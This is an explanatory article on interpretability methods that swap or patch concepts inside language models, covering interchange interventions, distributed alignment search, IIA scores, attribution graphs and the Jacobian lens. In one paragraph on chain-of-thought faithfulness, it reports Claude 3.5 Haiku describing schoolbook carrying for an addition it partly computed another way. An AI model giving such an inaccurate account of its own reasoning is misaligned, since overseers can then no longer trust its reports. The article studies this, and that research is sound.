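# Swapping an internal concept to test whether a model's answer depends on its intermediate inference

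## What a concept substitution is meant to test

Concept substitution, or swapping, is a technique in interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. A researcher gives a language model a prompt and, partway through the computation, replaces the model's internal representation of one concept with that of another, leaving the prompt unchanged. If the answer changes to match the new concept, this is some evidence that the answer depends on that concept.

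*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models, provides a much-used example. The prompt is the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". A person would reach the answer, 8, by thinking of a spider, but the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the experimenters replaced "spider" with "ant" inside the network, the answer changed to 6. Researchers disagree about how much one can conclude from such a result.

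### Layers, activations and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The text passes through a stack of layers, usually several dozen. At each layer, the network computes an activation for every token position in the sequence. An activation is a list of numbers, thousands of entries long in a large model. Researchers treat it as a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension per entry.

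The most important activation for swapping is the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, writes the update as a sum. Each layer adds the output of its attention module, which moves information between token positions, and then the output of its multi-layer perceptron, which works on each position separately and often retrieves stored facts. Because layers add to the stream rather than replace it, a contribution from layer 20 is still available at layer 40 unless a layer in between cancels it.

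The residual stream encodes little more than the identity of the current token at the bottom of the layer stack. At the top, a fixed matrix converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the next token. If the model works out "spider" on the way to "8", that intermediate result must exist as a pattern in the activations somewhere in between.

Swapping a concept requires an assumption about how the model represents it. Researchers usually assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, so that the extent of an activation along the "spider" direction measures how strongly the model represents a spider at that point. The survey by Barez and colleagues treats this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and lists counterexamples. Where it holds, a researcher can swap two concepts by measuring how much "spider"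 and how much "ant" the activation contains, exchanging the two amounts, and leaving the rest of the vector unchanged.

### A question with an unstated middle

The spider prompt is a two-hop question, meaning that answering it takes two linked facts, the first of which supplies an intermediate the prompt doesn't state. The answer can be written as g(f(x)), where x is the description "the animal that spins webs", f identifies the animal, and g returns the number of legs of any animal it is given. The intermediate inference is f(x), or "spider". Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) assembled 45,595 such prompts for *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* In one, the model must name the mother of the singer of "Superstition", which a person does by first thinking of Stevie Wonder.

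A correct answer does not show that a model took both hops. The training text may have contained the question, or something close to it, in which case the network could store "8" against the whole phrase and never compute f. Or the model could rely on a statistical shortcut. "Webs" and "legs" tend to occur near "eight", and that association might produce the answer without the model identifying an animal. On this prompt, memorization and the shortcut both give the same output as two-hop reasoning. Yang and colleagues think a model's predictions probably come from a mixture of pathways, from shallow matching of words that occur together to real multi-hop reasoning. If so, "does the model infer the spider?" may not have a yes-or-no answer, and it is better to ask how much of the output depends on the inference.

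The difference matters when someone edits a model. Suppose an engineer changes a model so that it says a spider has ten legs. If the model answers the web question by way of "spider", its answer to that question should also become ten. If it recalls the answer to the whole phrase, it will still say eight, and the engineer will have to track down every such phrase separately. In a swap, researchers apply the same logic to a single run by changing the intermediate concept and checking whether the answer changes accordingly.

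### Reading, deleting and swapping

The simplest way to look for the intermediate inference is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to distinguish the model's activations on prompts that imply a spider from its activations on prompts that do not. If the probe does well on new prompts, the activations contain information about spiders, or at least about something that usually goes with spiders.

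A model's activations may contain information that the model does not use. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, built a simple network in which a probe recovers information that, by construction, has no effect on the output. An experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* found something similar in a full-size model. Claude read short passages in languages such as Spanish, and the name of the language could be read from the activations about equally well whatever the task. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the activations changed the answer when Claude had to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it, but had almost no effect when Claude had to continue the passage or notice an inserted sentence in another language. The experiment covered only eight passages, but the difference was sharp, and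 it means that finding a concept in the activations is not enough to show that the model uses it for a given task.

Deleting the concept comes closer to testing whether the model uses it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) describes a method of removing a property from the representation and measuring how the prediction changes. In the simplest case, where h is the activation and w is the probe's direction for "spider", the edited activation is h − (h·w / w·w) w, which has no component along w. If the model stops answering 8, something in the deleted part was necessary for that answer.

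However, it is hard to say what. Other information may lie partly along the same direction, and almost any damage to the computation will make the right answer less likely. The hypothesis predicts only that the answer will no longer be 8, so any other token would fit. An unchanged answer is also inconclusive, because the model may hold the same information in a second place or reach the answer by another route once the usual one is gone, as Barez and colleagues point out in their survey.

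In a swap, the researcher predicts one particular new answer. The base is the input whose run the researcher alters, here the sentence about webs. The source is the input that supplies the new value, for instance a sentence that describes an ant without naming it. The counterfactual target is the answer that would be right if only the intermediate had changed, here 6. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, builds its tests from such pairs of prompts and calls the target the "counterfactual label". Some methods need no source prompt. The spider experiment, for example, used a precomputed direction for the word "ant".

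Geiger and colleagues explained the logic in 2021 with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two and then adds the third to their sum. The base input is (1, 2, 3), with the answer 6, and the source input is (4, 5, 6), with the answer 15. If the researcher has correctly located the sum of the first two numbers, moving it from the source run into the base run should produce 9 + 3 = 12. Neither input gives 12. A network broken by the intervention would be unlikely to output 12, and a network that had received the source's finished answer would output 15. The spider test is weaker in this respect if the source prompt also asks about legs, because 6 is then the source's answer.

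Swapping is the most demanding of these tests because it must remove the old value and supply the new one in a form that later layers can use, and those layers must then apply g to it. The researcher can also repeat the test with "crab" or "dog" and should get 10 or 4. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives an idea of how much harder this is than suppressing the old answer. The experiments used pairs of fill-in-the-blank prompts that share a relation but need different concepts. Deleting the original concept suppressed the original answer, but brought the partner prompt's answer into the model's ten most likely outputs in only 3.7 to 5.4% of trials. When the partner's concept was also added, that range rose to 27.6 to 60.9%. Adding the new concept without deleting the old one also promoted the new answer, but the old answer persisted more often.

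However, a correct prediction is weaker evidence when few answers are plausible. If the swap only removes "spider" and leaves "number of legs" intact, the model might well answer 6 or 4 anyway. Good experiments therefore include controls, such as changing the activation by the same amount in a random direction, and test several replacement concepts.

### Control, mechanism and faithfulness

If the swap works on most prompts of this kind, a researcher might draw any of three conclusions. The control claim is that a swap can redirect the answer. The mechanism claim is that the model's ordinary computation, without a swap, includes the step that the swap changes. The faithfulness claim is that an account of the model's reasoning matches that ordinary computation.

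Changing a model's behaviour by editing something inside it does not show that the edited part normally produces that behaviour. Pushing the hands of a clock changes the time it shows, but the hands do not drive the clock. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes this point using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of evidence. On the bottom rung, observations show which things go together. On the middle rung, interventions show how changing one thing affects another. Counterfactual claims, at the top, concern what would have happened in a particular case under an intervention that nobody observed. The paper's running example is a model's refusal of harmful requests. If editing an activation induces refusal, a researcher can claim that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not that this is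 the refusal mechanism. Probing is on the bottom rung, while deletion and swapping are both on the middle one. A swap therefore tests a more exact prediction than a deletion does, but it does not provide a higher grade of evidence.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of one family of methods for finding concepts in activations, grades evidence similarly. It counts a targeted intervention with the predicted effect as moderate evidence for a claim about mechanism. Stronger evidence would include tests of other pathways that might have produced the effect. Conversely, Barez and colleagues warn in their survey that finding and validating a mechanism does not guarantee reliable control over the behaviour, since success also depends on how the rest of the network responds to the edit.

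The literature uses "faithful" for two kinds of account. The first is a researcher's explanation of a model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an interpretation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the network will leave something out. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, formalize when a simple, readable algorithm counts as a faithful interpretation of an opaque network. "The model identifies the animal and then retrieves its number of legs" is an explanation of this kind, and a swap tests it directly.

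The other kind of account is a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out for itself. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask whether these written steps reflect the computation behind the answer. They require that the steps matter to the conclusion, that the conclusion depends on them, that they omit no critical cause, and that they are sound as reasoning. In one of their examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 and, when asked how, described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Researchers who traced its internal features found that it had partly used something like a lookup table for sums of numbers of about that size, which its description left out.

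A model might generate the explanation that spiders spin webs and have eight legs, and a swap on the original prompt might also succeed. The swap would then support the researcher's account of how the model computed 8. It would not show that the explanation is a report of that computation, because the model may have produced the explanation by a different process.

When swaps often succeed and the control experiments hold up, the claim that the swap controls the answer is fairly secure. Researchers mainly disagree about the mechanism. Geiger and colleagues see such interventions as the way to test whether a simple causal model accurately describes a network, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the intermediates as "causally load-bearing". Lamsiyah and colleagues reply with a counterexample from Makelov and colleagues, in which a patch changes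 the answer through a route that the network did not use before the intervention. Joshi and colleagues object that several explanations may fit the same results. Researchers also disagree about written reasoning. Many use it as evidence of the model's computation, but Barez and colleagues would not accept it as an explanation without further checks.

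## Interchange interventions, and the case that they reveal a model's causal structure

Atticus Geiger, Christopher Potts, Thomas Icard, Zhengxuan Wu and their collaborators have made the most developed case that swaps reveal a mechanism. In their view, a network implements an algorithm to the extent that changing a part of the network has the same effect as changing the matching part of the algorithm. For example, the algorithm might be "identify the animal, then look up its number of legs". If setting one part of the network to its "ant" value changes the answer as it would in the algorithm, and the match holds for other animals and other questions about them, then on this view the network implements the algorithm and that part represents the animal.

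In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues accept that a network's weights and activations already give a complete causal explanation of any answer. But people cannot understand an explanation made of billions of numbers, so they need a shorter description that is still true of the network. The paper compares this to a computer, whose processes can be described as hardware operations on bits or, in less detail but still precisely, as assembly code. A proposed algorithm for a language model should relate to its activations in the same way. Meteorologists and economists also look for simple descriptions of complicated systems, but they cannot set every variable to a value of their choice and run the system again. Interpretability researchers can do this with a network, so they can hold their claims to a stricter standard.

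This account of implementation also implies that what a location in the network represents depends on how later layers use it. Information that a probe can find there but the network never uses is not part of what the location represents. Someone who accepts that all the swaps match the algorithm, but denies that the network implements it, would have to explain what else implementation could consist of.

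### Activation patching, step by step

The basic operation is older than this theory. Vig and colleagues (2020) studied language models with causal mediation analysis, a statistical technique for estimating how much of a cause's effect passes through a given intermediate. Geiger and colleagues (2021) used swaps to test a complete hypothesis about a network's algorithm, and Meng and colleagues (2022) used them to find where GPT models store factual associations. The operation is now usually called activation patching. As *MIB* points out, that term also covers replacing an activation with zeros or noise, whereas an interchange intervention always takes its new value from another input.

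A patching experiment takes three runs. In the first, the researcher gives the model a "clean" prompt, such as the one about webs, and saves its activations. The second run uses a "corrupted" prompt, which may be the same text with added noise or a different question, say about the animal that builds anthills. In the third, the researcher repeats one of the first two runs but replaces a chosen activation, such as the residual stream at the last token after layer 20, with its value from the other run. The later layers then compute as usual.

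Patching a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is enough to restore the clean answer when everything else stays corrupted. Patching a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the clean activation is necessary for that answer. The two tests can give different results. Suppose the model stores "spider" in two places and later layers can use either copy. Corrupting one copy in the clean run leaves the answer at 8, but restoring one copy in the corrupted run also brings back 8. If later layers need both copies, corrupting either one changes the answer, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. A researcher who patches in only one direction may therefore miss a component that matters.

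Researchers often measure how much a patch shifts the model's scores, not just whether the answer changes. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025), a study of two-hop questions, uses the original answer's lead over the alternative answer in score. If Δ is the average lead without the patch and Δ′ is the average lead with it, the effect is (Δ − Δ′)/Δ. A value of 0 means that the patch left the average lead unchanged, 1 means that it eliminated the lead, and anything above 1 means that the alternative is ahead on average. The effect can also rise because the original answer's score fell, even if the alternative's score did not increase, so the study also tracked the alternative answer's rank among all possible output tokens.

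### When an algorithm counts as an abstraction of a network

An interchange intervention is a patch whose effect the researcher predicts with a causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. The researcher matches each intermediate variable to a location in the network, makes the same swap in the causal model and the network, and compares their outputs. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this order "what-then-where" because the researcher specifies the algorithm before searching for its location.

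The relation that the test aims to establish is causal abstraction. Let N be the network, A the algorithm, and τ a translation that turns states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables. Write N(x; I ← i) for the state of the network when it runs on input x with part I set to the value i. Then A is an abstraction of N if, for every input and every intervention that has a counterpart in the algorithm,

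τ( N(x; I ← i) ) = A( τ(x); τ(I ← i) ).

In words, changing the network and then translating the result gives the same outcome as translating first and then changing the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues note that in practice the translation of an intermediate variable covers only values that some real input produces. The test therefore does not show what the network would do with other values.

Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, find that researchers use several closely related definitions of abstraction and have not agreed on which suits which situation. Abstraction by interchange is one special case in their framework. They also propose a stricter relation, in which the network must match the algorithm's responses to interventions and also have a counterpart for each of the algorithm's individual mechanisms.

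Trained networks rarely satisfy the equation for every pair of inputs, so researchers report the share of pairs for which it holds. This is the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. For n inputs, with b as the base, s as the source, V as the variable, L as its supposed location and "output" as the final answer,

IIA = (1/n²) × the number of pairs (b, s) for which output N(b; L ← L(s)) = output A(b; V ← V(s)).

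L(s) and V(s) are the values the location and the variable take on the source input. An IIA of 1 means every swap gave the predicted answer. If base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and the IIA is the network's ordinary accuracy.

The addition network from the previous section, which by hypothesis computes a + b before adding c, shows how the measure behaves. Suppose the researcher has two candidate locations, P and Q, and doesn't know that P holds a + b while Q holds only a. Swaps among the three inputs (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 2, 1) give the following results.

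| Base | Source | Predicted answer | Observed, swapping P | Observed, swapping Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| (1, 2, 3) | (7, 2, 1) | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| (4, 5, 6) | (1, 2, 3) | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| (4, 5, 6) | (7, 2, 1) | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| (7, 2, 1) | (1, 2, 3) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| (7, 2, 1) | (4, 5, 6) | 10 | 10 | 7 |

The formula also counts the three pairs that use the same input as both base and source, and these always match. P therefore scores 9 out of 9, an IIA of 1. Q scores 5 out of 9, or 0.56, even though it does not hold the sum. Two of its matches occur because (1, 2, 3) and (7, 2, 1) have the same b, so swapping a alone has the same effect as swapping a + b.

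Even a location with no influence on the output would score 0.56 here. It would match the prediction on the three identical pairs and on the two pairs that combine (4, 5, 6) with (7, 2, 1), where the swap should change nothing because 4 + 5 and 7 + 2 both equal 9. An IIA of 0.56 is therefore worthless as evidence in this example, and in general an IIA means little unless we know what a wrong location would score on the same pairs.

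### A first test on a language model

In 2021, Geiger and colleagues applied the method to BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The task was to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences came from templates full of words such as "every", "no" and "not every", which interact in complicated ways. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". A tree-shaped algorithm produced the labels. It computed the relation between matching words in the two sentences, then between matching phrases, and finally between the sentences.

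After training on this task, BERT labelled 88% of the test sentences correctly, compared with 46% for an LSTM, an older kind of network. The experimenters suspected that BERT did well because it had learned something like the tree. To test this, they took one step of the algorithm at a time, such as the relation between the two object phrases, and looked for a place in the network that behaved like it. They sampled 1,000 examples that the network had labelled correctly. At each candidate location, they made the swap for all one million ordered pairs of examples, replacing the whole vector at a token position. Then they looked for the largest group of examples within which every swap gave the predicted label, and required that at least one of those swaps change the label.

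For nearly every step of the tree, they found a sizeable group in BERT and a much smaller one in the LSTM. The best match for the object phrases was in the fourth layer, at the position of the adjective in the first sentence's object. The swaps were far more selective than probes, which had indicated that the same information was present at almost every location they examined.

However, this measure favors the hypothesis because it selects the examples on which the hypothesis works best. The paper acknowledges that its conclusions apply only to those examples. The experiment does not show how BERT got the remaining sampled examples right.

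### Learning where the variable is

These swaps replaced whole vectors, and other early work replaced sets of individual entries. Both approaches assume that each variable has a set of entries to itself. But networks often spread a concept over many entries and use each entry for several concepts. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows with a tiny network how this can hide a real match.

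The network computes "p and q" for two inputs that are each 0 or 1. Its hidden layer has two entries, which are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

h₁ = p cos 20° − q sin 20°, and h₂ = p sin 20° + q cos 20°.

The network outputs "true" when h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. Suppose a researcher assumes that h₁ stands for p, and uses (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Replacing the base's p with the source's should give (1, 1) and the output "true". But the source's h₁ is 0.60 and the base's h₂ is 0.94. Their sum is 1.54, so the network outputs "false". The swap fails even though the network represents p and q separately. If the researcher first rotates the hidden layer back by 20 degrees, the first coordinate is exactly p and the second exactly q, and every swap succeeds.

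In a real network nobody knows the right rotation. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that the paper introduces, learns it. Let h_b and h_s be the base and source activations at one location, R a rotation matrix, and D a diagonal matrix with ones for the k rotated coordinates that are supposed to hold the variable and zeros elsewhere. The new activation is

h′ = R⁻¹ ( (I − D) R h_b + D R h_s ).

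The formula rotates both activations, takes the k chosen coordinates from the source and the rest from the base, and rotates back. Because R is a rotation, this equals h_b + P(h_s − h_b), where P projects onto the chosen k-dimensional subspace. The base activation therefore changes only within that subspace, by the difference between the two runs within it.

To find R, the researcher generates many pairs of base and source, uses the causal model to compute the right answer after each swap, and adjusts R by gradient descent to minimize

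Σ over pairs (b, s) of CE( network's output after the swap, causal model's output after the swap ),

where CE is the cross-entropy, a standard penalty for giving the right answer a low probability. The network's own weights stay frozen. The procedure amounts to searching for the subspace with the highest IIA, so the score on the training pairs is bound to be flattering. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, describe the proper test, which is to compute the IIA on swaps that played no part in the training. The tables in the original DAS paper give IIA on training data, and readers should treat its highest scores with that in mind.

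The first experiment in that paper used a small network that receives four objects and decides whether the first two are equal if and only if the last two are. The natural algorithm checks each pair and compares the results. DAS found subspaces in the first layer that behaved like the two checks, with an IIA of up to 1.00. The best match without a rotation reached 0.73. The rival hypothesis that the network just stores the first object for later stayed near 0.50, which is chance. The team also ran DAS on untrained networks. It failed on small ones, but its IIA rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input.

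The second experiment casts doubt on the view that a high IIA identifies the intermediate step. It used BERT on sentence pairs that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", where the key step is deciding whether the first word entails the second. DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 for a variable holding that decision. But the team then found that the subspace split almost perfectly, with an IIA of up to 0.98, into two parts, one for the identity of each word. In the paper's interpretation, the subspace held a "data structure" containing the two words rather than the result of comparing them. The subspace identified with the equality check did not split this way. A perfect score can therefore mean that the researcher has found the inputs to a step rather than its result. With the spider prompt, a successful swap could likewise move a description of the animal that later layers have yet to resolve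 into "spider".

### Boundless DAS on Alpaca

DAS requires the researcher to guess k, the number of dimensions in the subspace, and trying every value in a large model would take too long. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns k along with the rotation. It gives each rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1 that determines how much of its value comes from the source. Training adjusts where the block of high weights begins and ends, and gradually pushes every weight towards 0 or 1.

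Wu and colleagues applied Boundless DAS to Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters that Stanford researchers made by training Meta's LLaMA to follow instructions. They prompted it to say yes if an item cost between two given amounts, for instance 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and no otherwise. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. They wrote down four algorithms that would each solve the task perfectly, so correct answers could not show which of them, if any, Alpaca used, and trained Boundless DAS on each.

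| Hypothesis | What the swap exchanges | Highest IIA | Approximate IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Midpoint distance | The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | The range itself | 0.72 | 0.60 |

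The comparison between hypotheses is the most persuasive part of the study. The two boundary checks matched or exceeded Alpaca's own accuracy, while the other two hypotheses stayed a little above their baselines. If Boundless DAS could impose any algorithm on the network, all four should have scored about equally well. The good scores also clustered at particular layers and token positions, while the poor hypotheses scored weakly everywhere. Each variable needed only 5 to 10% of the available dimensions.

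Wu and colleagues then tested whether their findings carried over to new prompts. A rotation learned on the range 5.49 to 8.49 dollars reached an IIA of 0.94 on that range and 0.95 on an unseen range, 2.51 to 5.51 dollars. The IIA of the two-boundary version fell only a few points, to 0.83, whether they put irrelevant text before the instruction or asked for "True" and "False" instead of yes and no. It was still 0.71 on 1,000 prompts that Alpaca answered wrongly, which suggests that the model makes the same checks on those prompts and goes wrong elsewhere. As a control, they trained Boundless DAS on a LLaMA with random weights. The best IIA was 0.69, hardly better than the 0.66 from always giving the most frequent answer, and it fell to 0 in all the transfer tests.

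In their view, a researcher may conclude from an IIA of 100% that the model contains the causal structure in question, "though perhaps not the only correct abstraction". Alpaca's IIA was below 100%. The task also has only two possible answers, so a swap that merely pushes the model towards "yes" will often look correct. The transfer results are hard to explain that way, but a task with many possible answers is a stricter test.

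### Swaps whose predicted answer belongs to neither prompt

Two studies of in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, used swaps that were predicted to produce an answer neither prompt would normally produce. In *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, Tao, Chen and Liu (2024) gave models examples of a true-or-false task, but in some prompts replaced the label "true" with "cat" and "false" with "dog". They suspected that a model first works out the answer in an abstract form and then puts it into the words the prompt calls for.

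Suppose the source prompt uses the ordinary labels and the model outputs "true". The base prompt contains a different question and uses the animal labels, and the model outputs "dog". If the researcher copies the last token's vector from the source run into the base run, at a layer where the answer is still abstract, the model should output "cat", the animal label for "true".

In Gemma-7B, a Google model, swaps at layers 1 to 17 mostly left the answer at "dog", apparently because the model had not yet computed the source's answer. At layers 18 to 20, the answer became "cat" at least 70% of the time with nearly every set of labels. From layer 21 on, it was increasingly "true", as though the output word had already been selected. The pattern recurred in larger models, including Llama-3.1-70B. The order of the three outcomes is evidence for two separate stages, since a swap that only damaged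 the computation would not be expected to produce "cat" in the middle layers and "true" later. Tao and colleagues counted 70% as adequate support and reserved "very strong" for 90%.

The experiments in *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* come closer to the spider prompt, because the intermediate step is a fact about the world. Gemma-2-27B had to continue lists of pairs such as "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," with the capital of the last city's country, here Ottawa. The prompt never mentions a country. Other lists paired cities, universities or landmarks with telephone calling codes. In all of them, the model could get the answer by first identifying the country.

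If the model represents the country separately from the question, we should be able to move "Canada" from a prompt about calling codes into a prompt about capitals. The source prompt might end with Oshawa and be correctly completed by Canada's calling code, while the base prompt ends with Florence and is correctly completed by Rome. After the swap replaces Italy with Canada, the model should answer Ottawa.

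The experimenters patched attention heads, the units of an attention module, at the last token. One pair of heads in layer 24 had by far the strongest effect. When the experimenters moved the pair's output from prompts linking universities to calling codes into prompts linking cities to capitals, the capital of the university's country entered the model's ten most likely answers at least 73% of the time and came first more than 40% of the time. Without the swap, that capital typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands. The pair's output was also similar for prompts involving the same country, whatever they asked about, and different for prompts involving different countries.

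A general disturbance would not easily explain a rise from a rank in the thousands to first place. Still, the predicted capital did not come first in more than half of the cases, so the pair of heads is probably not the only route by which the country affects the answer. The model's reliance on these heads also depended on the prompt. The results above come from prompts with 20 examples. With only two examples, the cutoff must be loosened to a rank of about 1,000 to include a similar share of cases. Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller and less accurate model, showed a weaker and noisier version of the same mechanism. These results fit the suggestion by Yang and colleagues that models mix real two-hop reasoning with other routes, and they indicate that the mixture shifts with model size and the number of examples.

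### How well the methods locate variables

These studies used different tasks, models and pass marks, so their scores are hard to compare. *MIB* was meant to make such results comparable. In the part of the benchmark about finding variables, participants submit a location in the network and a "featurizer", a map that turns the activation there into separate features, as the rotation does in DAS. The benchmark then swaps the features that should hold a given variable and measures how often the model's behaviour changes as the causal model predicts. Some of the test data are private so that participants can't tune their methods to them.

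The tasks include two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions, and working out who receives something in a sentence about two people. RAVEL, the task most like the spider example, tests whether a method can isolate one attribute of a city, such as its country, from others, such as its language. The four language models range from GPT-2 Small, with 117 million parameters, to an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, so the benchmark provides little direct evidence about the largest current models.

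DAS performed best in the original comparison. Sparse autoencoders, which learn a large set of features from a model's activations, did no better than the raw entries of the activation. One likely reason is that DAS trains on examples of the swap it will perform, whereas a sparse autoencoder trains without any information about the variable. This makes DAS a good tool for testing an existing hypothesis but of little use for coming up with one.

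The benchmark paper also stresses that the choice of source inputs largely defines the task. For example, if the source sentence replaces a person's name with a random one, a method may find how the model prefers a name it has seen over one it hasn't, rather than how it works out who received the gift.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an open competition on the same benchmark. Three teams entered the part on finding which components matter for a task, but only one entered the part on finding variables. That team's two methods improved substantially on earlier results by using fewer dimensions and by replacing the rotation with a non-linear map. Using fewer dimensions makes the result more precise. The non-linear map is harder to assess. Sutter and colleagues (2025) showed that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently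 flexible map can align any algorithm with a network, so a higher score may be due as much to the map as to the model.

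## Swapping one unspoken concept, and the case that this exposes a reasoning step

With DAS, a researcher starts from an algorithm and uses swap results to locate its variables in the model. The interpretability team at Anthropic instead starts by looking for a representation it can name, such as "spider", without using any swap results. It then swaps that representation for another concept's and checks whether the new answer fits the replacement. If it does, the team concludes that the model was reasoning through the original concept.

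Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, explains the argument by comparing a representation that the model does not use for its answer to a scoreboard, which can be changed without affecting the game. If "spider" only recorded a computation that happened elsewhere, replacing it with "ant" would leave the answer at 8. The answer became 6, so the team concludes that the step that retrieves the number of legs took its input from the edited representation.

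This inference requires only one step that the researcher can name, not a complete algorithm for the task. That makes it practical for large commercial models, whose full algorithms nobody knows. For the same reason, a successful swap provides little information about how the model arrived at "spider".

### From Austin to Sacramento

The team published an early swap of this kind in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". A person would first work out that the state is Texas, which the prompt doesn't mention.

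To look for Texas inside the model with something easier to interpret than individual neurons, the researchers trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder. It reproduces the output of Haiku's multi-layer perceptrons using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers could label a feature by reading the passages that activate it. They substituted these features for the perceptrons, kept the attention patterns from Haiku's original run, and traced how strongly each active feature contributed to the others and to the answer. The resulting diagram, called an attribution graph, includes error terms for the part of the perceptrons' output that the features don't reproduce.

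Even after pruning, such a graph is complicated, so the researchers manually grouped features that had related meanings and similar roles. On the Dallas prompt, the "Dallas" group activated the "Texas" group, which combined with groups for "capital" and "say a capital" to promote "say Austin". The model also used some "shortcut" reasoning that did not go through Texas.

The graph describes the substitute network, so the researchers tested its predictions on Haiku itself. They finished labeling and grouping the features before measuring any effects. To inhibit a group, they set its features to a negative multiple of their original values. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and Haiku responded with other state capitals. Inhibiting "say a capital" led Haiku to produce completions that were not capitals. The state and the request for a capital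 therefore seemed to contribute separately to the answer.

To find a representation of another state, the researchers repeated the analysis on a prompt that named Oakland instead of Dallas. They found a group of California features in the position that the Texas group had occupied. When they inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

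The prompt still named Dallas, so neither the text nor the shortcut would have led to Sacramento. The later part of the computation apparently produced the capital of whichever state the researchers supplied. Swapping in other places also worked, although the researchers had to activate the new features more strongly when the place was not a US state. They suggest that such features fit less naturally into the rest of the computation.

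Because the researchers chose these strengths, the experiment shows that the Texas step can determine the answer, but not how much it normally contributes compared with the shortcut. The example was also selected from the cases that worked. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their cases to show that certain mechanisms exist, not to estimate how common they are.

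### The Jacobian lens

Attribution graphs take a lot of work to build and label for every prompt. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which the team introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, is much simpler to apply. It gives each vocabulary token one direction at each layer, which researchers compute once and can then use on any prompt. The idea is that a model should be able to put into words any concept it can use for reasoning. The team therefore looked for the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to produce "spider", either immediately or later in the text.

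Let h be the residual stream at layer ℓ and some token position, and let z be the residual stream at the final layer, at the same position or a later one. Adding a small vector δ to h changes z by approximately Kδ, where K is the Jacobian ∂z/∂h. The entry of K in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th entry of z changes with the j-th entry of h.

Leaving aside a normalization step, the model scores a token w by taking the dot product of z with a fixed vector u_w. Our small change therefore alters the score of w by about

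u_w · (Kδ) = (Kᵀu_w) · δ.

So Kᵀu_w is the direction in which a small step raises the score of w fastest.

On a single prompt, this direction depends on what the model is doing with the concept there. In the sentence about webs, for example, strengthening "spider" might raise the score of "8" more than that of the word "spider". To isolate the general tendency to say the word, the team averaged K over token positions, over all later positions, and over 1,000 passages of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long:

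J_ℓ = average of K, and v_w = J_ℓᵀu_w.

The vector v_w is the J-lens direction for token w at layer ℓ. To read an activation, a researcher multiplies it by J_ℓ and applies the model's usual output steps, which gives a ranked list of tokens. For the spider prompt, the list at intermediate layers includes "spider". Averaging over only ten passages gave better results than older lenses.

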